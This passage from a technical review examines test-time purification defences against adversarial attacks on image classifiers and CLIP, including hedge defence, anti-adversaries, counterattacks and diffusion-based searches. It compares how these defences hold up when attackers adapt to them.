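All three groups considered an attacker who knows about the second task. They had this attacker look for an image z that maximises

L_cls(z) − λ · L_aux(z)

so that the classifier gets the image wrong while the auxiliary loss stays low and leaves the purifier little to correct. The weight λ determines how much of the attack goes into keeping the auxiliary loss low.

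Mao and colleagues argue that this puts the attacker in a "lose-lose situation". An attacker who ignores the purifier lets it repair the image, while one who accounts for it must spend part of a limited budget on the second task. Their results for the best classifier on CIFAR-10, under 50-step attacks, fit this description:

| λ | Static model | With purifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3% | 64.6% |
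| 1 | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 74.4% | 73.2% |

At λ = 4 the purifier no longer helps, but the attack on the classifier is also 8 points weaker. They concluded that the attacker does best by ignoring the defence (λ = 0), and used that setting in their remaining experiments. Shi and colleagues also found that a larger λ made the attack on label consistency less effective. Hwang and colleagues reported that purification helped at every setting they tried.

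The trade-off in these results is real, but it applies only to this particular attack. The formula evaluates both losses at the received image without running the purifier, so the attack favours images that the classifier already mislabels and the purifier will leave alone. Such an image would defeat the defence, but the attacker only needs L_cls to be large at the purified image x*. The received image can have a high auxiliary loss, and the purifier can change it a great deal, as long as the classifier mislabels the result.

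The attacks by Croce and colleagues drop this condition. They run the purifier at every step, increase the classification loss on the purified images, and succeed where the combined loss failed. An attack is badly chosen if knowledge of the defence appears to weaken it, and Croce and colleagues cite the papers on the contrastive loss and AID-Purifier as examples of this mistake.

Sharing features with the classifier may even make the attacker's task easier. All three methods rely on one perturbation disrupting both classification and the auxiliary task, which requires the two losses to respond to the same changes in the image. Without a close link between the losses, lowering the auxiliary loss is unlikely to restore the label, but a close link lets an attacker who controls the features influence the direction of the search.

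### Replies and later versions

Croce and colleagues thank the defences' authors for answering questions during the re-tests, and none of the three groups appears to have published a rebuttal. *Robust Perception through Equivariance* (2023), a later paper from Mao's group, comes closest to a reply. It still repairs images at test time but argues that one constraint per image is too little and that a defence needs many.

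The new constraints come from equivariance, which means that when an image shifts or turns, the network's feature map shifts or turns in the same way. This can be checked at each location in the feature map, whereas the contrastive loss treats each view as a whole. An attacker then has to avoid or satisfy many conditions at once. Meeting these conditions still doesn't identify the correct class, because a feature map can move correctly with the image and be wrong at every location. The paper appeared after the 2022 re-tests, so their results don't show how well the denser version withstands attack.

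*PurSAMERE* scores images by reconstruction error, as SOAP did on MNIST. SOAP trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into features and rebuilds it from them. Shi and colleagues did not use this method on CIFAR-10 because autoencoders reconstruct realistic images poorly. *PurSAMERE* instead adds noise to the image, removes it with a much stronger denoising network and averages the error over several noise samples. It also looks for images whose neighbours also have low error, so that the search is less likely to stop at a narrow false minimum.

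In its original evaluation, the attacker targeted the whole system and knew the noise samples, which stayed fixed. The three 2021 papers used weaker tests. But SOAP also looked robust until outsiders attacked it, so an independent re-test would be stronger evidence.

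## Can the protected model's own outputs guide the search?

SOAP, the contrastive purifier and AID-Purifier each needed a second task or a detector. Other defences use only the protected model. They compute a score from its outputs and search the ball for an image that improves the score, which takes no extra training. But the attacker has already corrupted those outputs, so the defender needs some reason to think that a wrong output still contains information about the right answer.

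### Hedge defence

In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) tested how easily a wrong label changes. They ran nine attacks on 25 adversarially trained classifiers and added small random noise to the attacked images. On their strongest classifier, the noise alone raised accuracy from 66.7% to 78.8% under FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Under PGD, accuracy barely changed, from 69.2% to 69.3%.

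Their explanation is that adversarial training smooths the classifier around the correct class, so a small change to the image should affect a wrong prediction more than a right one. In technical terms, the correct class has a smaller local Lipschitz constant, which is the largest rate at which its loss changes with the image. Hedge defence therefore attacks every class at once and expects the wrong prediction to give way first. It solves

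maximise Σ_c −log p_c(x*) over all images x* with ‖x* − z‖_∞ ≤ ε_d

where p_c is the probability that the classifier assigns to class c, and each term of the sum is the cross-entropy loss for one class. Starting from a random point in the ball, the search takes 20 sign steps of 4/255 within its radius of 8/255.

The formula pushes against the wrong class less directly than this explanation suggests. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives an attacked picture of a dog a probability of 0.6 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.05 for the other eight classes combined. When the search follows the gradient of the summed loss, each of the ten terms pushes cat's raw score up by 0.6, and cat's own term also pushes it down by 1. The net push on cat is 10 × 0.6 − 1 = +5. By the same calculation, it is +2.5 on dog and about −0.9 on each of the others. So the search pushes cat's score up twice as hard as dog's. The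 label can still flip, because all the scores depend on the same pixels, and a change that lowers the scores of the eight unlikely classes may also lower cat's. Whether it does depends on the classifier.

Wu and colleagues also give an interpretation that fits the arithmetic better. Up to a constant, the summed loss is the number of classes times the KL divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between a uniform distribution and the classifier's output. Maximising the loss therefore moves the output away from uniform. Since attacked images often get unconfident predictions, this may move them back towards the sharper predictions typical of clean images.

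In the original tests, hedge defence raised the strongest classifier's accuracy from 66.2% to 72.7% under AutoAttack and from 71.8% to 83.3% under Square. When an image counted as robust only if it survived all nine attacks, accuracy rose only from 66.2% to 68.6%. Clean accuracy fell by half a point. For a classifier without adversarial training, accuracy under PGD stayed at 0%, and under AutoAttack hedge defence did no better than random noise (both about 1.2%). This is consistent with the claim that adversarial training supplies the stability, but it also means hedge defence cannot protect an ordinary classifier.

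The attacker in these tests knew the classifier and ignored the defence. According to Croce and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, equivalent to BPDA, that slightly reduced the defence's benefit on one model but didn't account for the random starting point. Croce and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own implementation of the defence. They attacked it through a shortened version, using BPDA and four random draws per step. The table gives their results for three adversarially trained classifiers.

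| Classifier alone | With hedge defence, attack on the classifier alone | With hedge defence, worst of both attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.2% |
| 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.2% |

Under the transfer attack, the gain is between 3 and 9 points, similar to the gain originally reported. Under the worse of the two attacks, the gain disappears, and the strongest classifier loses 2 points. It scores 61.0%, compared with the published 65.7%. Inference took 46 times as long as with the classifier alone.

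The re-test is consistent with the observation about noise. Many attacks stop at images whose wrong label is easy to change, partly because FAB and DeepFool look for small perturbations, and Square and RayS tend to stop querying once they succeed. But the observation only covers the images that those attacks happen to find. An attacker who runs the defence can look for an image that keeps its wrong label after the search, and for the strongest classifier such images were slightly more common than ordinary adversarial ones.

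### Anti-adversaries

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021), take the classifier's answer at face value and reinforce it. An attacker lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The defender doesn't know that label, so the purifier uses the predicted one, ŷ, and solves

minimise −log p_ŷ(x*), where ŷ is the label of the received image z

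The search starts at z and takes a fixed number of sign steps, two in the main configuration. The algorithm has no separate projection step, but K steps of size α can't move a pixel by more than K × α, so the search stays within an L_infinity ball of that radius around z.

Making the classifier more confident in its own prediction doesn't change the label, even when the label is wrong. If the classifier labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the purifier makes it more confident that the picture shows a dog. The purified system therefore agrees with the classifier alone on every image, including every image in the attacker's ball, so the two have the same adversarial examples and the same true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues say the defence inherits the classifier's decision boundary. They saw rare label changes caused by numerical inaccuracy, which disappeared with smaller steps.

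The purifier does change the confidence that an attacker sees. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 in the raw scores, which gives it a probability of 0.88. As the attacker reduces the lead to 1 and then to 0.1, the probability falls to 0.73 and 0.52, so the attacker can see that the attack is making progress. If the purifier adds 10 to the lead of whichever class is ahead, the three probabilities become 0.999994, 0.99998 and 0.99996. An attack that relies on the loss now gets almost no signal, and rounding may remove what is left. Just past the boundary, the correct class's probability drops to 0.00004. The purifier has left the boundary in place but almost flattened the slope leading to it, which is obfuscation in the sense of Athalye and colleagues.

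Alfarra and colleagues argue for their purifier in the black-box setting, where the attacker can only query the system. They analyse SimBA, an attack that tries one small change at a time and keeps those that make the correct class less probable. They examine how much SimBA can achieve with a fixed number of queries when the purifier takes a single step, and how this depends on whether the defender's step is larger than the attacker's. In some of the cases they consider, SimBA fails to construct an adversarial image. They acknowledge that an attacker with access to the classifier can bypass the purifier by computing the attack on the classifier alone.

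So the defence is meant for an attacker who can read confidence scores, has neither the classifier nor a good substitute for it, and doesn't think to ignore the scores. Croce and colleagues tested attacks that don't fit this description. Under RayS, the label-only attack mentioned earlier, accuracy fell from the published 79.2% to 66.6%, the same as the classifier alone. The published figure came from a range of attacks that excluded transfer. A gradient attack transferred from the classifier left accuracy at 63.7% with or without the purifier.

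The original evaluation also included a decision-based attack, which left both systems with 86.0% accuracy. Croce and colleagues suspect that the attack was set up wrongly or stopped too early, because that is so close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Even so, equal accuracy is what we would expect if the decision boundary is unchanged.

A defender worried about attacks like SimBA could also withhold the confidence scores. This stops the attack from running in its usual form and adds no inference time, whereas the purifier multiplies inference time by eight. Users would lose the scores, but scores close to 1 for nearly every image aren't of much use to them.

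### Counterattacks for CLIP

CLIP is a model that matches images to text. Its image encoder and text encoder turn their inputs into vectors called embeddings. They were trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP chooses the caption whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. It can do this "zero-shot", without training on those classes.

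Adversarial training tends to damage this generality. In the tests by Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, fine-tuning CLIP on attacked images from one dataset lowered its average clean accuracy on 16 other datasets from 61.5% to between 40% and 51%. They therefore proposed to leave the model alone and change the image with a test-time counterattack (TTC):

maximise ‖E(x*) − E(z)‖₂ over all images x* with ‖x* − z‖_∞ ≤ 4/255

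where E(z) is the embedding of the received image. The search moves the embedding as far as it can from where it arrived. Earlier researchers had used the same objective to attack CLIP without knowing the label, hence the name "counterattack".

Nothing in the formula specifies where the embedding should go. The argument for it is that an attacked image sits in what Xing and colleagues call a toxic surrounding, so that leaving is likely to be an improvement. For a clean image, leaving is likely to do harm, and the defender needs a way to tell the two apart. They propose the relative drift under random noise n:

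τ = ‖E(z + n) − E(z)‖ / ‖E(z)‖

They found that small noise moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, while larger noise moves them disproportionately far. They call this "false stability", and use it to decide whether to counterattack:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to each pixel of the received image and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, classify the noisy image and stop.
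3. Otherwise, start from the noisy image and take two gradient steps that increase the distance from the received embedding, projecting back into the ball each time.
4. Average the initial noise and the two later perturbations, with weights of about 2%, 12% and 87%, add the result to the received image and classify it.

The noise in the first step is also necessary for the search. At the received image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so there is no useful direction to follow.

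Xing and colleagues offer an incomplete theoretical explanation for false stability. They argue that random noise should barely move an attacked image's embedding, because PGD follows the direction in which the embedding responds most strongly and random noise has only a tiny component in that direction. But random noise has only a tiny component in any single direction, whether the image is clean or attacked. To explain why noise moves an attacked image's embedding less than a clean one's, they would also have to show that the embedding responds less in all the other directions after an attack, which they don't.

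Wu and colleagues found wrong predictions less stable than right ones, which seems to contradict false stability, but the two findings concern different things. Wu and colleagues checked whether noise changed the labels given by adversarially trained classifiers, and their clearest results came from attacks that stop close to the boundary. Xing and colleagues measured how far the embedding drifted in the original CLIP, under a PGD attack that kept pushing after it had succeeded. In Wu and colleagues' tests, PGD images barely reacted to noise, and none of them recovered on the classifier without adversarial training.

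Xing and colleagues measured the accuracies in the table, which are averages over the 16 datasets under ten steps of PGD. They adapted hedge defence and the anti-adversary to CLIP themselves.

| Method | Clean | Attack budget 1/255 | Attack budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 61.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Random noise of up to 4/255 | 61.6% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Anti-adversary | 57.4% | 12.0% | 0.5% |
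| Hedge defence | 56.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Averaging over flips and crops | 61.8% | 33.3% | 7.8% |
| TTC | 59.8% | 39.2% | 20.6% |

TTC has the best robust accuracy at both budgets, but averaging the predictions over nine flipped and cropped versions of the image, without any search, achieves most of the same improvement at 1/255. Averaging does better than TTC on CIFAR-10, 41% to 29%, although its results vary more between runs.

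For the larger attack, the counterattack needed five steps instead of two, which lowered its clean accuracy to 56.0%. The loss varied by dataset, and on ImageNet clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two steps and to 34.0% with five. For defenders who don't know the attack budget, Xing and colleagues recommend no more than three steps. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 similarly increases robust accuracy at 1/255 from 39.2% to 44.5% but lowers clean accuracy from 59.8% to 47.8%.

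The attacker in all these tests had CLIP's weights and gradients but did not know about the counterattack. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an adaptive attack could bypass it. In an appendix, they describe such an attack, in which the attacker would approximate the counterattack with a single gradient step, include that step in the loss, and run PGD on the result. They do not report accuracy under this attack.

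Other researchers found that TTC can fail even when the attacker knows nothing about it. *FPT-Noise* reports 39.2% accuracy for TTC under PGD at 1/255, consistent with the original paper, but only 6.9% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, ran 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 on ten datasets, and TTC's accuracy was 6.8%. The 20.6% in the table isn't directly comparable because it comes from ten steps and a different set of datasets. Still, a defence isn't strong if its accuracy depends on how long the attacker ran PGD.

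### The successors to TTC

Both later methods keep TTC's objective but change the rule for when to apply it. *FPT-Noise* measures the drift twice, with noise of 4/255 and of 32/255, and subtracts the smaller drift from the larger. It treats an image as attacked if the difference, relative to the embedding's length, exceeds 0.32. This rule uses the other half of Xing and colleagues' finding, that large noise moves attacked images disproportionately far.

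Images above the threshold get the full counterattack. Images below it also get the full counterattack if it makes their embedding more than 1.125 times as long, which the defence treats as a sign of an attack. Otherwise the defence scales the change down, so an image with a difference of 0.22 gets about 37% of it. The defence also adjusts the strength of the initial noise to each image and averages the final prediction over flips and crops. The formula for the search includes no L_p limit, so only the size of the noise and the two steps keep the result near the received image.

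The reported average accuracy over the 16 datasets is 55.1% under ten steps of PGD at 1/255, 56.9% under AutoAttack, and about 60% on clean images. The attacker knows the model's weights but is unaware of any defence, and no attack in the main experiments runs the defence. AutoAttack is usually stronger than a short run of PGD, so it is a bad sign that it does less damage here. *FPT-Noise* attributes this to AutoAttack's greater effect on the length of the embedding, which makes its images easier to recognise. An attacker who knew that could try to keep the length normal.

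The comparisons in *FPT-Noise* also need some caution. Under AutoAttack, hedge defence has the same clean and robust accuracy as CLIP alone, to two decimal places, on all 16 datasets. A search that changed the images would be very unlikely to produce this, so hedge defence was probably not running. Under PGD, the paper reports 20.4% for hedge defence and 24.1% for the anti-adversary, but Xing and colleagues measured 13.8% and 12.0% in what should be the same test. The ablations replace three components in turn, but none removes the averaging over flips and crops, which achieved 33.3% by itself in Xing and colleagues' tests.

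Kim and Um argue that TTC fails under strong attacks because it relies on a single corrupted image and a poor test for corruption. In their tests on 20 datasets, the embedding's drift under noise rose with attack strength on some datasets and fell or levelled off on others. Their method, multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC), measures how far the embedding moves when the image is slightly rotated, shifted, rescaled, blurred or recoloured. This drift grew steadily with the attack budget on every dataset.

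MAC makes one randomly altered copy of the received image and counterattacks the copy and the original separately, each within 8/255 and with four steps. It then multiplies each perturbation by a weight between 0 and 1:

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.7) / 0.01))

where d is the drift of that version under a further random alteration. The system classifies by averaging the similarity scores of the two versions. Kim and Um describe the weighting as soft, in contrast to TTC's hard threshold, but it is only soft very close to 0.7. A drift of 0.69 gives a weight of 0.27 and one of 0.71 gives 0.73, while 0.65 already gives less than 0.01 and 0.75 more than 0.99.

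MAC was tested against attackers who knew only CLIP and against one who knew the whole defence. The latter used 100 steps of PGD, running all of MAC at each step, and got a gradient with BPDA by treating MAC as the identity in the backward pass. The table gives averages over ten datasets.

| Attack | CLIP alone | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps, 4/255 | 0.0% | 6.8% | 45.2% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 0.1% | 8.4% | 47.4% |
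| Carlini-Wagner (L_2) | 0.1% | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Attack designed for MAC, 4/255 | 0.0% | 2.4% | 17.5% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 58.7% with MAC and 58.9% without. MAC lost more than half of its robust accuracy when the attacker knew about the defence, but Kim and Um present this as a success because MAC still beat TTC. The attack did not target TTC, so TTC's 2.4% is at most a loose upper limit on the accuracy it would keep under an attack designed for it. Two rival defences for CLIP kept 36.2% and 29.8% under the same attack, which did not target them either.

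The 17.5% may be too high as well. As described, each attack step uses the same two versions of the image as the defence, and only one of them is randomly altered, so the attacker averages over very few random draws. The attack also treats rotations and shifts as the identity when computing gradients, which is a poor approximation, and an attacker could compute the exact gradient instead.

It is also unclear how much of MAC's benefit comes from searching a ball. Without the rotations, shifts and changes of scale, its robust accuracy under PGD fell from 45.2% to 6.0%. MAC uses these operations both to produce the second version of the image and to measure the corruption. Even a small shift can change individual pixels by far more than 8/255, so the altered copy usually lies well outside the L_infinity ball around the received image. The search itself still contributes, since averaging over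 several versions without a counterattack helped little in Kim and Um's tests.

### Towards the prediction or away from it

The three basic methods move the image in different directions. If an attacked picture of a dog arrives with the label cat, the anti-adversary moves it further towards cat. TTC moves it away from its current embedding without considering the classes. Hedge defence attacks every class at once, which raises the scores of the leading classes and lowers the rest. With only two classes, the summed loss is lowest when both have a probability of 0.5, so a small step that increases the loss from any other point also increases confidence in the predicted label, just as the anti-adversary does.

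Reinforcing the prediction leaves the label unchanged, so it is safe for clean images but can't correct a wrong label. This holds only if the search makes the predicted label more probable. The anti-adversary adapted for CLIP doesn't guarantee that, because it increases the cosine similarity between the image and the leading caption, and the similarity to another caption can increase more. The label can then change, which is how the method could raise robust accuracy from 2.7% to 12.0%. Clean accuracy fell by 4 points, so some labels did change.

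Moving an image away from the model's prediction can fix a wrong label but also spoil a correct one, so the defence must reliably detect attacked images. In MAC, replacing the measure of corruption with TTC's drift under noise lowered robust accuracy by 37.7 points. Most of MAC's advantage over TTC under strong attacks therefore seems to come from detecting when to counterattack.

That gives an attacker who knows the defence a second way to defeat it. Against TTC, the attacker only needs to find a misclassified image whose embedding drifts by at least 0.2 under small noise. TTC then treats the image as clean and adds only random noise, which by itself left CLIP with 3.9% accuracy at a budget of 1/255. Against MAC, the attacker would look for a misclassified image with a drift below 0.7. Neither attack has to overcome the counterattack, which either never starts or has almost no weight.

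## Can a diffusion or score model search the ball better?

PixelDefend could not use gradient ascent to find a likelier image because its PixelCNN's likelihood was too rugged. A diffusion model provides a smoother gradient, so a purifier can take ordinary projected gradient steps. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2023) runs such a search in an L_infinity ball. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) replaces the ball with a penalty. *PurSAMERE* looks for a flat minimum in an L_2 ball.

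### A gradient towards likelier images

To train a diffusion model, the developer takes a clean image x, draws an image ε of random values from a standard normal distribution, and forms the noisy image x + σε, where σ is the noise level. The network receives the noisy image and σ and learns to predict ε.

A network that can do this has also learned which nearby images are likelier. Let p_σ be the probability density of images with noise of level σ. The gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_σ, has one entry per pixel and points in the direction in which the log-density rises fastest. Researchers call this gradient the score function. It is different from the purifier's score S, which is a single number. Tweedie's formula gives the best estimate of the clean image behind a noisy image y:

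y + σ² ∇ log p_σ(y)

Subtracting the predicted noise from y also gives an estimate of the clean image. If both estimates are the best possible, the predicted noise must equal −σ times the score function.

Adding noise smooths the density, which makes the gradient usable. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a local search starting at 0.5 got stuck on a narrow false peak at 0.55 and never reached class B's peak at 1. At noise level 0.2, the false peak contributes less than 2% of the density at 0.55, and the density rises all the way from 0.5 to B's peak. But too much noise causes the same error as too large a radius. At noise level 1, B's peak merges with class A's larger peak at −1, and the gradient at 0.5 points towards A.

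The prediction error also gives a bound on the likelihood. If ε̂ is the network's prediction, then

log p(x) ≥ C − E[w · ‖ε̂ − ε‖₂²]

where E is the average over noise levels and noise draws, w is a weight that depends on the noise level, and C is a small constant. Reducing the average error raises this lower bound, though not necessarily the likelihood itself. Developers often set w to 1 because it gives better-looking images, which loosens the connection further. A PixelCNN computes the likelihood exactly, whereas a diffusion model provides only a noisy estimate of a bound, but one that an optimiser can improve.

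### One step of the search

Suppose an "image" is a single pixel and clean images cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For noise of level 0.2, the best possible network predicts 4 × (noisy value − 1). The received value is 0.5, and one step of the search goes as follows:

1. Draw the noise, say ε = 0.3, and add it: 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.56.
2. Predict the noise: 4 × (0.56 − 1) = −1.76.
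3. Compute the error, −1.76 − 0.3 = −2.06, and square it to get 4.24.
4. Take the gradient of the squared error with respect to the image: 2 × (−2.06) × 4 ≈ −16.5. It is negative, so raising the pixel reduces the error.
5. Raise the pixel by the step size, say 0.1, to 0.6, and project the result into the ball around 0.5.

The next step starts from 0.6 with new noise. At the clean value of 1, the same noise draw would give a squared error of only 0.0036.

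For a real image, step 4 runs backpropagation through the diffusion network. An attacker who wants the exact gradient of the whole purifier has to differentiate through that backpropagation, which takes a lot of memory. Most of the tests below therefore use approximate gradients.

### Likelihood maximisation

Chen and colleagues call their search likelihood maximisation. It solves

minimise E[w · ‖ε̂ − ε‖₂²] over all images x* with ‖x* − z‖_∞ ≤ 8/255

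where ε̂ is the prediction for x* with noise added. They would have preferred to minimise the error of a model that knows the image's class, but the defender doesn't know the class. They limit the radius to keep the search from drifting into another class. On the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images, robust accuracy rose with the radius and then fell, and they settled on 8/255, the same as the attack budget.

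The search takes five steps, each with one random noise level and one noise draw. Each step divides the gradient by its L_1 norm, adds it to the sum of the earlier ones (momentum) and changes the image by 0.1 times the total. If the code does exactly this, five steps can change the image by at most 1.5 in L_1, or about an eighth of a brightness level per value on average. That is far too little to undo an attack of 8 levels, and the radius would hardly matter. The radius did matter in the tests, so the code probably divides by the mean absolute gradient instead. In that case, most pixels would reach the edge of the ball in the first step.

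The purified image then goes to a diffusion classifier, which uses a diffusion model that takes a class label as an extra input. The classifier adds noise to the image, predicts the noise once for each class, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. By Bayes' theorem, if every class is equally common and the bound is tight, the probability of a class is proportional to exp(−error). Suppose the average error is 102 for dog, 105 for cat and 110 for each of the other eight classes. The classifier then gives dog a probability of 95% and cat about 5%. The same group later studied certified guarantees for diffusion classifiers.

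Chen and colleagues calculate that an ideal diffusion classifier would have 100% robust accuracy, but this model minimises the error on the test images as well as the training images. It has in effect memorised the clean version of every test image with its label, so an attack of 8/255 is unlikely to succeed. The classifier they trained had 35.9% robust accuracy. Its prediction errors on attacked images were much larger than the ideal model's, and they added the search to move images to where the model works better.

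### How much the search contributes

Chen and colleagues tested on 512 CIFAR-10 images with AutoAttack, using BPDA, which treated the search as the identity in the backward pass. The table separates the search from the classifier. "Fast" is a version of the diffusion classifier that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once.

| Search | Classifier | Clean | L_infinity, 8/255 | L_2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
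| None | Diffusion | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% |
| One random noise level per step | Diffusion | 88.2% | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| One random noise level per step | Diffusion, fast | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% |
| All noise levels at every step | Diffusion | 93.2% | 73.2% | 80.3% |
| One random noise level per step | Ordinary | 87.9% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| All noise levels at every step | Ordinary | 95.0% | 2.3% | 12.5% |

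Adding the search to the diffusion classifier raises robust accuracy by 44 points under L_infinity and 8 under L_2, but lowers clean accuracy by 5. Most of the defence's L_infinity robustness therefore depends on the search. When Chen and colleagues replaced the search with DiffPure, which doesn't restrict the purified image to a ball, DiffPure and the diffusion classifier together reached 69.9%.

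The last row counts against the idea that likelier images are safer. Averaging over all noise levels follows the stated objective more closely than sampling one level at random, yet it leaves an ordinary classifier with 2.3% accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that the averaged search moves the image to where the diffusion model assigns a high likelihood, but where a different classifier may not be reliable. They also suggest that random noise levels smooth the system's response to small changes, which removes some adversarial examples.

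Chen and colleagues deny that the randomness merely weakened the attack. They cite a test with 100 noise draws per gradient, but that test measured how similar repeated gradients were. They don't report the ordinary classifier's accuracy under an attack with EOT. For the complete system, they report 68.75% accuracy on 64 images, whether the attacker averaged over 1, 5 or 10 draws.

They also compared BPDA with exact gradients, but only for a one-step search because they lacked the memory for more steps. Accuracy was 69.5% with exact gradients and 69.9% with BPDA, a difference of two images. They conclude that BPDA is sufficient, but one step moves the image less than five do, so the identity should approximate a one-step search better than a five-step one.

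Two other attacks were weaker than BPDA. The first, which left accuracy at 77.5%, looked for misclassified images that already had a low denoising error, so that the search would leave them unchanged. This attack has the same weakness as the combined losses used against SOAP and similar defenses. The second tried to match the classifier's output for an image of another class. Accuracy under it was 90.0%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 89.9%, so the attack had no effect and provides no evidence of robustness.

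When Chen and colleagues trained the fast classifier with cross-entropy instead of the denoising error, its robust accuracy was 0%. This is better evidence that the attacks can succeed, because an evaluation that gave every diffusion classifier high figures would not have produced this result.

The headline figure for the fast version is 75.7%, compared with 70.9% for the best adversarially trained network tested on the same images. The test used only 512 images, so the 75.7% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points either way and is not clearly ahead of the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues later reached with adversarial training. Nobody appears to have published an independent re-test.

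The results on other datasets come from smaller samples. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, with a budget of 8/255, the defence had 53.1% robust accuracy, 14 points more than the diffusion classifier alone and 10 more than the best adversarially trained network. On 256 images from a nine-class version of ImageNet, at 4/255, it beat adversarial training by less than 2 points.

The defence is also slow. The fast version takes 1.43 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.01 seconds for an ordinary network, and the version with 80.1% robust accuracy takes nearly 10 seconds. Most of this time goes to the classifier, since the five-step search with an ordinary classifier takes 0.1 seconds. *ADBM* (2024), which presents a diffusion purifier that works with an existing classifier, estimates that Chen and colleagues' method needs several hundred times as much computation at inference as its own.

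### A penalty instead of a ball

Zhang and colleagues call their defence ScoreOpt. They look for the image most likely to be the original, given the received image z. By Bayes' theorem, this means minimising

−log p(x*) − log p(z | x*)

The denoising error stands in for the first term. The second term depends on how the attacker turns a clean image into z, which the defender doesn't know. They try three replacements:

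- **No second term.** The search starts at z, and only the number of steps limits how far it goes. With many steps, both clean and robust accuracy fall, because the image drifts towards a typical one and loses its own content.
- **A penalty on distance, λ‖x* − z‖₂².** Clean accuracy stays high, but robust accuracy drops a lot and depends heavily on λ.
- **A penalty on the distance between the denoised versions of x* and z.** Both accuracies level off as the number of steps grows, and Zhang and colleagues chose this version.

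None of these uses a hard ball, which would let the image move freely up to a fixed distance and no further. They use a penalty that discourages all movement but sets no limit. Suppose the received value is 0.5, the clean value is 1, and the denoising error is (x − 1)². A search with a radius of 0.5 returns 1. With a distance penalty of λ = 1 it returns 0.75, and with λ = 9 it returns 0.55, which the classifier in the earlier example still misclassifies. The third version probably works better because its penalty keeps the image near a denoised version of z, which has already lost part of the attack, instead of near the attacked version.

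The search takes only about five steps, each with a random low noise level. In a variant called ScoreOpt-N, the search changes the noisy image instead and then removes the noise in one step.

Zhang and colleagues tested ScoreOpt on 512 CIFAR-10 images with an L_infinity budget of 8/255. Under BPDA with EOT, the basic version kept 82.9% accuracy and ScoreOpt-N kept 90.6%. They then ran a stronger test, PGD with EOT, using gradients computed through a single denoising step to approximate the search. Accuracy with the same classifier fell to 67.7%. With a larger classifier it was 71.5%, compared with 72.5% for an adversarially trained network of the same type, though ScoreOpt had higher clean accuracy (95.2% compared with 93.0%).

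The stand-in's gradients may also be too weak. Zhang and colleagues compared them with exact gradients, but only for a one-step search. Under L_infinity, both attacks succeeded on about 51% of images. The approximation could get worse over five steps, which they didn't test. There appears to be no independent re-test.

They also placed ScoreOpt in front of an adversarially trained classifier, which raised accuracy from 72.5% for that classifier alone to 72.6%, a gain of less than one image in 512. They report the improvement as 71.5% to 72.6%, but 71.5% is ScoreOpt's accuracy with an ordinary classifier. Under L_2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, the combination reached 89.1%, 2.3 points above the adversarially trained classifier alone.

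Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, object to limiting the distance from the input because the limit may keep the purified image in the region where the classifier errs. They also point out that maximising likelihood can cause errors where classes overlap. If two classes have broad peaks that merge into one, the likeliest image lies between the classes, near the decision boundary. Their method, COUP, therefore increases the image's likelihood and the classifier's confidence together. This keeps a correctly labelled image away from the boundary, but it pushes a confidently misclassified image towards the wrong label, as the anti-adversary does.

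### Why PurSAMERE looks for a flat minimum

*PurSAMERE* minimises the same denoising error, averaged over several noise draws at one noise level, and calls it the expected reconstruction error, R. When the noise is small,

R(x) ≈ d + σ² (‖s(x)‖₂² + 2 · tr ∇s(x))

where d is the number of pixels and s is the score function. The trace, tr ∇s, adds up the curvature of the log-density along every pixel's axis. The first term in the brackets is zero wherever the density has no slope, which includes valleys as well as peaks. The second is negative at a peak and positive in a valley, so it tells them apart. An earlier purifier that simply followed the score function could stop at any point where it vanished.

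In the one-dimensional example, the bracket is −200 at the peaks of both A and B, and about +19,800 in the valley between them. The value is the same at both peaks, even though A's is twice as high, because R depends on a peak's curvature, not its height. This avoids one failure of a likelihood search, which always selects A once the ball is large enough to reach it.

Minimizing R creates another failure, because the sharpest peak has the lowest R. The false peak at 0.55 is only 0.02 wide, so its bracket is about −5,000, compared with −200 at the genuine peak. Larger noise would smooth the false peak away, but *PurSAMERE* finishes its search at very low noise, where errors in the learned score function can create false minima of R.

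Its remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique that researchers developed for training networks. The purifier minimises the worst value of R near the image instead of the value at the image itself:

minimise max R(x* + e) over all changes e with ‖e‖₂ ≤ 1.5, subject to ‖x* − z‖₂ ≤ ε_d

The bracket never rises above −100 within 0.1 of B's peak but exceeds +10,000 within 0.1 of the false peak, so the false peak no longer attracts the search. The purifier approximates the inner maximum by moving the image a distance of 1.5 up the gradient of R. It computes a new gradient there, uses it to update the image from its original position, and projects the result into the ball.

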